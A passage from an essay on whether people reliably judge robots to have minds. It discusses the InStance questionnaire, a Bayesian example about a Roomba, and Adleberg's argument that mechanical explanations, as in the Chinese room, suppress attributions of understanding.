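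Current questionnaires don't distinguish these ways of thinking. One of the best developed, the InStance test, has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of a child-sized robot called iCub. In one scenario, iCub leans towards another player's cards while the player is looking away. People move a slider between two descriptions, that iCub was trying to cheat and that it lost its balance for a moment. Each person's average slider position across the scenarios gives a score from 0 to 100.

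Datteri objects that choosing the "cheating" description doesn't show that someone believes iCub wanted to cheat, or that they expect it to pursue this desire rationally. A person might also avoid the description for fear of seeming naive. Some supposedly non-mental descriptions are ambiguous too, since saying that iCub "tracked" a girl's hand may imply that it represented where her hand was.

This leaves the remark that a robot vacuum wants to go to the kitchen as weak evidence that it has desires. Suppose, for illustration, that people would make the remark 90% of the time if the robot had desires and 80% of the time if it only moved as though it did. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that it had desires should become only slightly more confident after hearing the remark:

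(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 11%

The true percentages are unknown, but the film of the triangles suggests that movement alone can make people talk this way very often.

### Can an explanation make a mind harder to see?

The opposite reaction may be unreliable too. Many people who learn that a Roomba consists of switches and rules feel that it couldn't possibly understand anything. Adleberg argues that we are less likely to treat something as an agent once we have a mechanical explanation of what it does, and that we then struggle to think of it as conscious.

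She bases this on other people's experiments. The philosophers Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran gave people stories that explained the characters' behaviour in terms of either neuroscience or thoughts, desires and plans. After reading the neuroscientific versions, people were less likely to say the characters had free will and moral responsibility.

The psychologist Anthony Jack and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they answered questions about stories and videos. Some questions were about what people were thinking or feeling, and others were about physics. In one physics problem, the driver of a moving snowmobile fires a flare straight up and then brakes hard, and the reader has to say whether the flare will land in front of the snowmobile. Thinking about minds increased activity in one network of brain regions and reduced it in another, while thinking about physics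 did the reverse. Adleberg concludes that it is difficult to reason in both ways at once.

She thinks this makes many famous thought experiments unfair, including the Chinese room. Leibniz, for example, imagined a human body enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor walking around inside would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. But the body belongs to a human being, who presumably doesn't stop perceiving when someone describes their parts.

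Searle predicted that people would stop thinking a humanlike robot had a mind if they learned that someone inside it was matching symbols by rule. If Adleberg is right, people might react this way even if the robot did have a mind, because learning how it worked would make them think of it as a mechanism.

The evidence for this is still indirect. Nahmias and his colleagues asked about free will and responsibility, not understanding, and Jack and his colleagues measured brain activity rather than opinions about machines. Adleberg proposes a more direct test, in which everyone reads the same mechanical description of a system such as the Chinese room. Some also see pictures of the person inside looking up rules, while others see the room from outside as it communicates with Chinese speakers. She predicts that the second group will say more often that the system has conscious states, and will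 take longer to answer when they say it doesn't.

Researchers could run a similar experiment with a Roomba, giving everyone the same explanation of the bumper and the program. Half would then see a diagram of the circuit, and half would see the robot getting around a chair. If the second group more often said the robot understood that something was in its way, the difference would have to come from the pictures, because both groups would have the same explanation of how it works.

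One result in the children's study seems to point the other way. The experimenter explained the word "programmed" to 16 children, and 13 of them said the machines could choose to go against their programming, compared with about half of the other children. But the experimenter explained the word only to children who asked what it meant or seemed confused, so their answers may reflect their confusion rather than the explanation.

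Adleberg's argument also depends on her claim that a mechanical description is irrelevant to whether a system is conscious. This is plausible if she means the style of the description, since someone could describe any person that way. But the facts in a mechanical description can be very relevant to whether a system understands something. An owner who learns that a basic Roomba has no map has a good reason to stop thinking that it remembers where the kitchen is.

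To separate the style of a description from the facts, we can describe a person the way we would describe the robot. When someone sees a chair and walks around it, light changes the activity of cells in their eyes, those cells affect others, and eventually muscles contract. This description may produce the same feeling that nothing in the system could understand, although the person clearly understands that there is a chair in the way. So the feeling can't distinguish the person from the Roomba. A better reason to treat them differently is that only the person can still think about the chair after leaving the room.
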